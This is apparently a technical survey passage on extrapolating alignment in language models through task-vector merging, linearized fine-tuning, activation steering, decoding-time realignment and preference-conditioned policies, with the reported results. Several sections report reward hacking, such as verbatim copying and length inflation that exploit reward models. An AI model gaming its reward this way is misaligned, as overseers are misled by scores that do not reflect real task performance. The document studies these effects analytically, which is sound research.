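Some of this turnover must be luck, because each model had ten attempts per problem, and a problem solved once in ten attempts could easily go unsolved in a rerun. But luck alone wouldn't make the overlap depend on the distance between coefficients. Models with neighbouring coefficients shared more than 80% of the problems that either solved, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to about 55% for the models at a = −2 and a = 3.

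The turnover is useful in practice because a model that looks no better on average can still solve problems that the others miss. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 problems. Merged models between the two endpoints together solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised the total to 88.

Training changed nearly all 64 layers of the larger model by similar amounts, but swapping only the middle 32 layers between the two endpoints reproduced the whole change in behaviour. The outer layers had almost no effect on this change, but they may add to the damage at large coefficients because extrapolation moves them just as far. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues suggest freezing some layers during training, or using low-rank adapters, to get a more focused direction.

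### Two ways to go past an expert

The formula at the start of this section extrapolates beyond an expert by moving away from the other expert, whereas ExPO moves away from the model that the expert was trained from. The difference between an expert and its starting model is called a task vector, so ExPO adds more of the expert's own task vector.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, compared the two directions. Their model predicts how vehicles will move rather than generating language, and they use it to create dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving systems. From one pre-trained model they trained an adversarial expert, which tries to cause collisions and near misses, and a realistic expert, which favours plausible driving.

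Extrapolating directly between the experts soon produced unstable models, and rewards dropped sharply once a went below 0 or above 1. Adding task vectors was much more stable and let the researchers strengthen either behaviour in a controlled way.

The algebra shows how different the two methods are. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained model, Δ₁ the adversarial expert's task vector and Δ₂ the realistic expert's. The direct formula becomes

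θ(a) = θ₀ + a·Δ₁ + (1 − a)·Δ₂

At a = 2, the direct method gives θ₀ + 2Δ₁ − Δ₂, which doubles the adversarial task vector Δ₁ and subtracts the full realistic task vector Δ₂. The task-vector method can produce θ₀ + 2Δ₁ without subtracting Δ₂.

The experts' training weights suggest why the subtraction does harm. The adversarial expert was trained with weights of 0.9 on causing danger and 0.1 on realism, and the realistic expert with the reverse. Suppose, as a first approximation, that each task vector acts in proportion to those weights. At a = 2 the two methods then correspond to these settings:

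| Method | Parameters | Weight on danger | Weight on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | θ₀ + 2Δ₁ − Δ₂ | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Task vector | θ₀ + 2Δ₁ | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Under this approximation, the direct method gives realism a negative weight when *a* exceeds 1.125, and so steers towards implausible driving. The task-vector method keeps the expert's balance of 9 to 1 and only makes the steering stronger.

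Both experts had also learned to prefer trajectories that stay on the road. At a = 2, the direct method exaggerates the differences between the two task vectors but keeps what they share at its original strength. The task-vector method doubles the shared part as well.

The same arithmetic applies to a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert. Extrapolating past the helpfulness expert, directly away from the harmlessness expert, increases helpfulness but also subtracts what the harmlessness expert learned about avoiding harm. If both experts also learned to write clear answers, that shared skill stays at its original strength while the changes that set them apart grow.

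Direct extrapolation isn't always the worse choice, since it worked over a fairly wide range for programming. The two programming models had the same training apart from the strictness of the tests. The difference between them was the tendency the researchers wanted to control, so subtracting the loose model removed something unwanted.

### Scaling preference vectors up and down

Liang and colleagues varied the coefficients on their helpfulness and harmlessness vectors, which were fixed at 1 in the refusal experiment described earlier. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, they first set each coefficient to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores changed smoothly, and negative coefficients reversed the behaviour as expected. Reversing harmlessness has little use, but reversing a neutral preference such as verbosity could be useful.

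A finer sweep of coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, in which strengthening one vector didn't consistently improve the other objective. When Liang and colleagues gave both vectors the same coefficient, the scores followed a smooth curve that peaked at about 1. If such a curve were exactly quadratic, the scores would lose a quarter of the gain at 1.5 and all of it at 2.

They also tested commonsense knowledge with CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The model kept its knowledge as long as the coefficients stayed within what they call reasonable ranges. This is a useful separate check because a reward model could keep giving high scores to fluent text from a model that had forgotten basic facts. But multiple-choice questions don't test whether a long answer stays coherent, so a stable score doesn't rule out degenerate text.

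A coefficient of 1 already moves the parameters far in this method, because each vector runs from one expert to its opposite. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the task vectors of the helpful and unhelpful models had a cosine similarity of −0.711, so they pointed in roughly opposite directions. If they are equally long, the vector between the two models is about 1.85 times the length of either. Adding the harmlessness vector brings the total to about three times the distance that training moved one expert, assuming its experts moved equally far.

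The text doesn't degenerate even after such a large step, which suggests that DPO moved each expert's parameters only a short distance. This also shows that coefficients from different methods can't be compared directly.

Adding more vectors lengthens the step away from the starting model. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, Liang and colleagues added one vector for psychologically supportive answers and another for honesty. Both new qualities improved, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. Both scores were still well above the starting model's 0.25 and −2.27. A measure of interference between the vectors rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four.

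### Larger gains and a possible scoring problem

Liu (2025), in *PEO*, combines merging and extrapolation. The method first merges a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert, then adds a multiple of each expert's task vector. In terms of the starting model, the result is

θ₀ + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂

where the coefficients now add up to more than 1. An equal merge followed by half of each task vector, for example, gives a₁ = a₂ = 1. This keeps the balance between the objectives and doubles the strength.

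The theoretical argument resembles the one for ExPO. Liu treats each task vector as approximately a large gradient step on its own objective, with an error that grows with the square of the distance from the starting point. Adding the vectors should then continue optimizing both objectives at once while that error stays small.

The reported gains are very large. On prompts from AlpacaEval, these were the scores with Llama 3 8B as the base (for cost, which measures harmfulness, lower is better):

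| Model | Helpfulness reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 0.54 | −10.18 |
| Helpfulness expert | 3.70 | −11.12 |
| Harmlessness expert | 2.21 | −11.24 |
| Equal treatment of both in DPO | 3.21 | −11.13 |
| PEO | 12.06 | −12.24 |

Training the helpfulness expert raised the reward by 3.2 points. Extrapolation then raised it by another 8.4 without further training. The gains on cost were less consistent. On another set of prompts, called Vicuna, PEO had a cost of −14.95, slightly worse than the helpfulness expert's −15.60.

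A jump that large could mean that DPO had stopped far short of the optimum, or that the model had moved towards text that the scorer overrates. The reward and cost models come from BeaverTails, which also supplied the experts' preference data, so they may share its biases. The length inflation under ExPO makes the second explanation plausible. Human ratings of the extrapolated answers, together with their lengths, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

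### Training for extrapolation with a linearized model

If the second-order term causes the trouble, one remedy is to train a model that doesn't have one. Let z(x; θ) be the token scores that a model with parameters θ gives for text x. The first-order expansion around the starting model is

z(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ z(x; θ₀) + J(x)·Δ

where J(x), the Jacobian, records how much each score changes with each parameter. A linearized model uses the right-hand side as its actual output. Training then looks for the best Δ while the starting parameters stay frozen.

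*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) compared task vectors from ordinary DPO with vectors from DPO in a linearized model, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the base. The helpfulness vector's coefficient stayed at 1 while the verbosity vector's coefficient rose from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. A reward model scored the answers to 100 prompts.

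With the ordinary vectors, helpfulness collapsed at some settings and the scores jumped between others. Some of these models reached very low verbosity scores but became much less helpful. With the vectors from the linearized model, the scores changed smoothly throughout the sweep, and helpfulness was higher at comparable verbosity for almost all of it.

This agrees with the Taylor analysis. At a coefficient of 5, the ordinary network's second-order term is 25 times as large as at a coefficient of 1. The token scores of a linearized model have no second-order term.

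However, the evidence is limited to average scores for one small model on 100 prompts. The two kinds of vector may also differ in length. If the linearized ones are shorter, a coefficient of 5 changes the parameters less, which would account for some of the smoothness. Linearized training took modestly longer, at about 3.5 hours per objective on one GPU compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO.

Even a perfectly linear model can be pushed too far. If its token scores are z₀ + a·JΔ, the probability of each token is proportional to

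p₀ · exp(a·JΔ)

This has the same form as the closed-form optimum, with JΔ replacing the reward and 1/a replacing β. A large coefficient therefore acts like a weak KL penalty and concentrates probability on the tokens whose scores the vector raises most, whether or not they make a good answer. Linearizing removes the damage from curvature in the network, but it doesn't correct a direction that is partly wrong. Extrapolating next-token scores directly has the same problem.

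### Steering activations

Activation steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text. A developer records activations for two contrasting kinds of text, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference at some layer during generation. Liang and colleagues took their idea of subtracting opposites from this technique. Large multiples shrink the original activation's contribution because, in most current language models, each later layer works on a copy of the activation that has been rescaled to a standard length. Suppose the steering vector is as long as the original activation and perpendicular to it. After rescaling, the original activation contributes 71% of its usual amount at a coefficient of 1, 32% at 3 and 10% at 10. That contribution carries the information about the user's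 request and the text so far, so when the coefficient is too large, the output can stop reflecting either and become repetitive. The coefficient at which this happens depends on the length of the vector and on the layer, so it has to be measured for each combination.

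## Extrapolating next-token probabilities at decoding time

A system can also extrapolate without building a new model. It runs two trained models side by side, scores every candidate next token with both, and extends the difference between the scores. Liu and colleagues call their version decoding-time realignment (DeRa). Changing its multiplier λ approximates training with a different KL penalty, so a developer can try many penalties without retraining. Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for generation.

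### From one trained model to other penalties

Rearranging the closed-form optimum gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

R(x, y)/β = log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) + log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which responses the model favours. Training with the weaker penalty β/λ would put λR/β in the exponent of the closed form in place of R/β. Substituting the line above gives a distribution proportional to

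p₀(y|x) · (p(y|x)/p₀(y|x))^λ = p(y|x)^λ · p₀(y|x)^(1−λ)

This is a geometric mixture of the aligned model and the reference model. It equals the reference model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. When λ is above 1, the reference model's exponent is negative, and the mixture corresponds to a weaker penalty than the one used in training. For example, if training used β = 0.1, λ = 5 corresponds to a penalty of 0.02.

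Normalizing this mixture would require a sum over all possible responses. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time and normalize over the vocabulary. If z and z₀ are the aligned and reference models' scores for the next token, the new distribution is

softmax(λ·z + (1 − λ)·z₀)

where softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. At λ = 5, the combined score is 5z − 4z₀.

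### How a rare token takes over

Suppose an ordinary token has probability 0.5 under the reference model and 0.4 under the aligned model. A rare token that makes no sense in the sentence has probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.00001. Training made the rare token ten times as likely, but the aligned model still almost never produces it. The formula multiplies the ordinary token's reference probability by 0.8^λ and the rare token's by 10^λ. The last column gives the rare token's share of the probability after renormalizing over these two tokens.

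| λ | Ordinary token, before renormalizing | Rare token, before renormalizing | Rare token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0.0025% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.1 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.054 | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The rare token becomes more likely than the ordinary one at λ ≈ 5.2, but a long answer is likely to contain a nonsense token at a smaller λ. If every position in a 256-token answer involved this choice, the chance of at least one nonsense token would be 0.6% at λ = 1, 8% at λ = 2 and 63% at λ = 3.

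The tenfold increase may be unrelated to the reward. A token with a one-in-a-million probability rarely appears in training, so its score changes mostly as a side effect of changes to other tokens. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a few accidental increases are enough to produce incoherent text.

*EpiCoDe* (2025) analyses how such errors grow. In the notation used here, the combined score contains λ times the aligned model's error minus (λ − 1) times the reference model's. If the two errors are equally large and uncorrelated, the combined error is typically 2.2 times as large as one model's at λ = 2, 6.4 times at λ = 5 and 13.5 times at λ = 10. Errors that both models share largely cancel, so with a correlation of 0.99 the factor at λ = 10 is only about 1.7. An aligned model probably shares most of its errors with the reference model it started from, which helps explain why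 moderate values of λ often work.

Contrastive decoding uses the same arithmetic to steer a stronger model away from a weaker one, usually with a safeguard. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a version with a mask that keeps only tokens whose probability under the stronger model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.04, so the mask excludes the rare token at every λ. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) explains that the mask is meant to block implausible tokens that arise only from the subtraction. DeRa's basic sampling algorithm has no such mask.

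The problem persists in recent work on models that read images and text. *Beyond Logits* (2026) reports that subtracting scores reduces hallucinations but degrades the language, and that it often produces invalid tokens by amplifying rare ones. Masks help but reduce variety, because they leave only high-probability tokens. They also can't correct distortions among the tokens they keep. If training raised a plausible token from 0.05 to 0.1, it would pass the mask, and at λ = 5 it would get 91% of the probability it shares with the ordinary token. The text might be readable but exaggerated.

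### Why tokens and whole responses give different answers

Even with two perfectly trained models, applying the formula token by token generally gives a different distribution from applying it to whole responses. In the exact whole-response mixture, the probability of an opening depends on every continuation that could follow it, but the per-token version normalizes at each token without accounting for those continuations.

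Suppose a response can begin with A or B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. A has one continuation, while B has a good one and a bad one that are equally likely under the reference model. Training leaves the probability of each opening at 0.5 but makes the good continuation three times as likely as the bad one.

| λ | Responses that begin with B, per token | Responses that begin with B, exact mixture |
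|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% |

The best response begins with B, but the per-token version still chooses A half the time, because the two models agree on the openings. Here the approximation produces coherent text with too little reward. If the "good" continuation actually exploited the reward model, the approximation would offer some protection.

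A simpler case is raising a single model's probabilities to a power, which is what the mixture reduces to when the reference model is uniform. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that doing this token by token gives a different distribution from doing it to whole responses. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which one opening leads only to uncertain continuations. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives that opening 21.3% of the total probability, while squaring each next-token distribution gives it 30.8%. The per-token method can therefore pick an opening that has no good continuation.

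Sequential Monte Carlo can correct for this by generating several partial responses in parallel, weighting them to account for the mismatch, and periodically replacing low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies it to powers of one model's distribution, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to combinations of several models. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers miss their target distribution under realistic compute budgets.

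### Experiments with λ up to 10

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at the penalty corresponding to each λ. In the toy task that rewarded only summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, DeRa and the retrained models received similar rewards and had similar length distributions. Summary quality fell for both as λ rose.

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The aligned model had β = 0.1, and λ ranged from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates stayed close to those of the retrained models, even above λ = 1. Some settings above 1 also beat the original aligned model, which suggests that its penalty was stronger than necessary. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a model aligned by DPO, values of λ below 1, which correspond to a stronger penalty, did better.

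DeRa matched the retrained models less closely on another measure. Liu and colleagues took pairs of summaries that people had ranked and checked how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. They found that the gap between DeRa and the retrained models grew with λ, and concluded that the approximation is no longer good when λ is above 1.

The two results are compatible. The judge read only text that the systems generated, whereas the ranked summaries came from elsewhere and could be unlikely under both systems. Two systems can generate similar summaries and still score text differently when neither would normally generate it, and errors in rare tokens would show up first in such text.

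The clearest signs of incoherence are the two examples mentioned earlier. The fused words in the credit-card warning, such as "circumstanceshould", came from Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, at λ = 10, although the discussion of this example lists values of 5 and 100 but not 10, so the exact setting is uncertain. Liu and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and further limited these to the smallest set holding 95% of the probability. These limits help little if they apply after the scores are combined, because a bad token may already be near the top. Liu and colleagues also stored both models at 4-bit precision to save memory. The resulting rounding errors may differ between the two models, and a large λ would amplify any difference.

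The copied list of arguments came from PaLM 2, which had to rewrite the list without adding content. It rewrote the list cleanly at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 its output included a stray number and the fragment "text20".

### Over-optimization or a poor approximation?

Text can degenerate at high λ because the exact optimum at penalty β/λ is bad, since the weaker penalty lets flaws in the reward dominate, as it would after retraining. It can also degenerate because decoding doesn't reach that optimum, either because the trained scores contain errors or because probabilities are normalized at every token.

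Comparing DeRa with a retrained model helps to tell these causes apart. If the retrained model fails in the same way, the reward and the weak penalty are the likely cause. If it still writes well where DeRa fails, the approximation is the cause. By this test, over-optimization caused the drop in quality in the length task.

On Reddit summaries, the close win rates suggest that the approximation was good enough for typical output. They don't rule out over-optimization, since two systems can agree closely while both get worse. The retrained model is also only an approximation, because training at a weak penalty may stop well short of the optimum.

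The response at λ = 5 in the argument task probably shows both reward exploitation and amplified error. The reward model scored text only on whether it added content, and a verbatim copy adds none, so copying exploits the reward. The reward does not favour a stray number, so that looks more like an amplified error. The fused words in the credit-card answer are also hard to explain as something people would prefer. Liu and colleagues published no retrained responses for these two prompts, so this diagnosis is an inference.

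Lowering λ reduces both problems, but retraining at the chosen penalty addresses only the approximation. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising penalties and retraining at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains one model to reproduce DeRa's next-token distribution, including at extrapolated settings. This removes the need to run two models, but the new model learns from the per-token mixture and can inherit its errors.

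*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) chooses tokens by the ratio of aligned to reference probability, which is the limit of very large λ. The paper argues that this maximizes the reward more directly than sampling from the aligned model, assuming that the aligned model is optimal. In the two-token example, the ratio is 10 for the rare nonsense token and 0.8 for the ordinary one, so choosing by the ratio alone would select the nonsense token.

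### Degradation before the text becomes incoherent

Some abilities decline at much lower values of λ. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, built a version of DeRa into a single model. They added one layer at the bottom, trained only that layer with DPO, and combined the scores computed with and without it. They tested values of λ from 0 to 2, with these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

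| λ | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5% |

Arena-Hard and the first turn of MT-Bench measure how well a model answers a single request, and scores on both improved above λ = 1. Follow-up answers and maths got steadily worse over the same range. A developer who tuned λ on single requests alone would choose a setting that worsens the model's answers in longer conversations.

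Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse follow-up answers to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations. Lowering λ to 0.3 for the second turn, while keeping it at 2 for the first, raised the second-turn score to 7.71. The decline was therefore mostly due to the λ used for the second answer rather than a poor first answer.

Longer responses may account for some of the apparent gain, as they did with ExPO. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9.5 percentage points, but by 5.3 after correction for length. With Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 24.4% to 34.3% over the same interval, while maths accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.7%. Separating over-optimization from approximation error in these results would require models retrained at each penalty.

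### Combining several experts

The formula extends to several experts that start from the same reference model. Suppose the experts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and multipliers λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to Λ. The mixture is then proportional to

p₀^(1−Λ) · p₁^λ₁ · p₂^λ₂ · … · pₙ^λₙ

When the multipliers are preference weights that sum to 1, the reference model's scores cancel. The result is Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding, which takes a weighted sum of the experts' next-token scores. With two experts and weights of (5, −4), the combined score is 5z₁ − 4z₂. This is DeRa at λ = 5 with the second expert in place of the reference model. Two separately trained experts probably share fewer errors than a model and its own starting point, so the subtraction cancels less of the error.

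Shi and colleagues prove that the combined distribution falls short of the optimum by at most 2·e^C·L, where C limits the divergence from the reference model. L is the largest error in any expert's log-probability for any response, common or rare. The experts' errors average to at most L with ordinary weights, but can add up to 9L at (5, −4). They also acknowledge that using per-token decoding for a whole-response distribution is a limitation.

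Their test of negative weights used one expert trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. These are the average scores over 200 prompts:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (3, −2) | (4, −3) | (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, as intended. Helpfulness rose until (4, −3) and then dropped, although its weight was still increasing. In the arson example, the answer at (5, −4) contained a few non-words, such as "spectaces". The merged model's answer was readable at (2, −1), but the model began repeating "Start" at (3, −2) and produced nothing else at (5, −4).

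Combining scores may work better under extrapolation than merging parameters because each expert runs with the parameters it was trained with, so every score comes from a working model. An extrapolated merge runs the text through a network that nobody trained, and errors can build up from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which selects a bad token only if it has the highest score. In the two-token example, greedy decoding still picks the ordinary token at λ = 5, whereas sampling picks the rare one 38% of the time.

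Ordinary weights can also promote unlikely tokens when the experts' probabilities differ sharply. Suppose one expert gives token A a probability of 0.98 and token B 0.0001, and the other expert does the reverse. Both give token C a probability of 0.01. At equal weights, A and B each have a geometric mean of about 0.0099, so C becomes slightly more likely than either, with about a third of the three tokens' combined probability. This might explain non-words at (0.5, 0.5), such as the "welfDescriptor" that Kim and colleagues found.

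Combining scores does not fix experts that have learned to exploit their rewards. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-objective decoding on helpfulness and humor. The method responded smoothly to the weights, but like the other methods that train on those rewards, it was more likely than training-free methods to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without producing meaningful responses.

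Their own method, MATO, uses no trained experts. It prompts one model separately for each preference and combines the resulting distributions. It then repeatedly moves the result away from the unprompted model's distribution, with a KL penalty for diverging from the combined distribution. With their settings, the steps converge to twice the combined scores minus the unprompted model's scores, which is the DeRa formula at λ = 2. The penalty therefore limits the extrapolation regardless of the number of steps.

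## Policies that take the weights as input, at the edge of their training range

Merged models and combined token scores use the preference weight as a multiplier, so a weight of 2 has a definite effect even if nobody has tested it. A conditioned policy instead reads the weight as text tokens in its prompt, such as "80%", and can learn only from training how those tokens should change its output.

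### How a model learns what a weight means

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes MO-ODPO, one of the simpler training methods. For each training prompt, the method draws random weights, rounds them to one decimal place, and writes them before the prompt beside the objectives' names. The model then produces two responses. Reward models, which are not given the weights, score both, and the response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one. A DPO update makes that response more likely when those weights precede the prompt.

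The same two responses can get opposite labels under different weights. If one scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.8, the first wins when helpfulness has weight 0.8 and the second wins when it has weight 0.2. The model therefore has to use the weights to predict the label.

This works only if the model already produces responses that trade one objective for the other. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B with low-rank adapters, its outputs hardly varied with the weights, even after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their setup, because Gupta and colleagues fully fine-tuned a larger model and got a wide range of outputs.

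Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, uses PPO on the weighted reward instead of labelled pairs. Both methods optimize an average over the sampled weights, so a setting that is never sampled contributes nothing to training. The model may interpolate well between the settings it was trained on, but beyond them its behaviour depends on how it generalizes.

### Where the training weights fall

Several of these methods draw their weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In its symmetric form it has one parameter, the concentration k, and its density is proportional to

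(w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ)^(k−1)

At k = 1 the exponent is zero and every list of weights is equally likely. Above 1, the density is highest where the weights are equal. Below 1 the exponent is negative, so the density rises towards the edges and corners, where some weights are close to zero. For two objectives, the formula gives these shares:

| Concentration k | Draws above 0.9 on a given objective | Draws between 0.4 and 0.6 |
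|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 46.7% |

Adding objectives makes samples near the corners rarer. Under uniform sampling with n objectives, the chance that a given objective gets a weight above 0.9 is 0.1^(n−1), which is 1% with three objectives and one in 10,000 with five. A developer who adds objectives without changing k therefore removes most of the training near the corners.

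Rounding, by contrast, makes the corner settings more common in training. With continuous sampling, the exact setting (1, 0) has probability zero. Rounding to one decimal place turns every draw with a first weight above 0.95 into (1, 0), so at k = 1 about 5% of MO-ODPO's training prompts contain each corner setting.

Lee and colleagues prove that training on an average can favor a policy that does badly in a small region of weights if it does slightly better elsewhere, because rare settings have little influence on the average. At k = 5, a gain of 0.01 points over the rest of the range outweighs a loss of 11 points where one objective's weight is above 0.9. Such a loss would barely change the training objective, but real training does not necessarily make that trade, because training at 0.7 also teaches the model something about 0.9.

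### Two opposite ways to collapse

Gupta and colleagues varied the concentration on two tasks and found a different failure on each. On helpfulness and harmlessness, low concentrations produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. Higher concentrations made it easier to steer. On summaries, where one reward is for full coverage and the other is for short, factual text, high concentrations made the policy produce similar summaries at every weight. The best settings were 1.0 for helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.7 for summaries.

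Lee and colleagues found a similar split when they trained MAESTRO's policy with fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's general assistant dataset. They tried concentrations of k = 0.5, 1 and 5. The centre-heavy k = 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it was the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Sampling at k = 0.5 recovered much of that front.

The closed-form optimum helps explain how a policy can end up ignoring its weights. A policy that ignores them can do no better than the optimum for the average training weight. The value of the training objective at its optimum has a slope in w equal to the mean gap between the two rewards, and that gap rises at the rate Var(r₁ − r₂)/β. So if the sampled weights don't vary much, reading them improves the training objective by about

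Var(w) · Var(r₁ − r₂)/(2β)

The variance of the preference weight w is 0.125 at k = 0.5 and 0.023 at k = 5. Sampling mostly near the centre (k = 5) therefore gives the model less than a fifth as much incentive to use the preference weights. Sampling mostly near the corners (k = 0.5) gives a strong incentive but few balanced examples, which fits the policy that could be helpful or harmless but not both.

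The formula also suggests that objectives in sharp conflict need less variation in the weights, because the gap between their rewards varies more. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness scores, and −0.35 between humor and helpfulness. If the rewards have equal variances, the gap's variance is only about 22% larger for the first pair, which seems too small a difference to explain why only one of the two fronts collapsed.

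### Choosing the training weights with an adversary

Since the best concentration depends on the task, MAESTRO adjusts it during training. It starts with uniform sampling and repeats three steps:

1. The policy answers eight prompts, each with weights drawn from the current Dirichlet distribution.
2. An adversary compares the weighted scores and shifts the distribution towards weights where the policy scored poorly. For this comparison, it replaces each reward with an approximate rank within the batch, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate.
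3. The policy answers 64 more prompts with weights from the shifted distribution, and PPO updates it on the actual weighted reward.

A Dirichlet distribution spreads training over a neighbourhood of weights. If the adversary instead chose the single worst weight, training would improve the policy only at that weight, and the target could jump whenever a different weight became the worst.

On HH-RLHF, the adversary matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered the same span as k = 5 with better trade-offs within that span. Its advantage was much larger for humor and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the difficult weights.

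Lee and colleagues report that an adversary settles on interior weights rather than the corners. The policy appeared to do well at the corners because its weighted reward was far higher there than near the centre. In the router example, the best weighted reward is also higher at both corners than in the range where the sound answer wins. An adversary would concentrate on that range and ignore the two corners, even though they have the worst answers.

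MAESTRO therefore remedies neglected trade-offs, but it is a doubtful remedy for reward hacking. If a corner policy exploits its reward model, it scores highly, so the adversary treats that corner as needing no further training.

The wording of the prompt also affects the extremes. MAESTRO's prompt includes a sentence describing each objective. The one for humor specifies a brief, casual reply with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. When Lee and colleagues removed these descriptions, leaving only the names and percentages, the policy covered less of the range at its ends. The descriptions helped most with humor and helpfulness, probably because "100% humorous" could mean many things and the description steers the model towards the kind of humor that the scorer rewards.

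Some of what the policy learns carries over to other objectives. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and tested it on humor and helpfulness, changing only the prompt prefix, and then did the reverse. The transferred policies covered most of a front, and their range was four to five times as wide as that of the untrained base model given the same prompts. So training taught the policies a fairly general ability to follow stated percentages, though the test kept those percentages within the usual range.

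### Putting the weights into the parameters

Conditional Language Policy (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate copy of some layers for each objective and shares the rest. It mixes the copies in proportion to the preference weights, as Rewarded Soups does with whole models. Unlike Rewarded Soups, it trains all the copies together, drawing new preference weights at each step, so the mixtures themselves are trained. Wang and colleagues tested three versions, which copied the whole model, only its attention layers or only its final layer.

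In summarization tests with small T5 models, copying the whole model or the attention layers gave wide, evenly spaced fronts, while copying only the final layer or writing the preference weights in the prompt mostly gave clustered results. The policy that copied the whole model responded well to its preference weights after 10,000 training steps, whereas the prompt-based policy needed 60,000 and still covered less of the range. The prompt-based policy gave nearly the same results at every preference weight with 60 million parameters, but its results spread out with 770 million.

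Lee and colleagues add that the Conditional Language Policy work found prompt-based policies sensitive to the sampling distribution, and easier to steer as that distribution narrowed. The incentive formula predicts the opposite, so it leaves out something important, possibly that a narrow range of weights is easier to learn in a limited number of steps.

Panacea (2024) also acts on the parameters, using low-rank adapters in which each direction of change has a strength, called a singular value. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Panacea embeds the preference weights among these strengths. A weight of 0 switches the corresponding direction off. According to Lee and colleagues, Panacea samples weights uniformly but adds extra samples at the corners, which guarantees training at exact settings that a continuous distribution would never produce.

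### Scores at the best-served and worst-served weights

Lee and colleagues report each method's weighted reward at the weight it serves worst, along with the difference between its best-served and worst-served weights. Adding the two gives the score at the best-served weight, which for MAESTRO is probably at or near a corner. These are the results on BeaverTails:

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness, worst | Best | Humor and helpfulness, worst | Best |
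|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 2.33 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 2.19 | −0.05 | 2.26 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 2.19 |

MAESTRO scores by far the highest when each method is judged at the weight it serves worst, but both merging methods beat it when each is judged at the weight it serves best. Panacea has the lowest scores at its best-served weight, despite its extra corner samples. Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea for a different model, so these scores may be a poor guide to the original.

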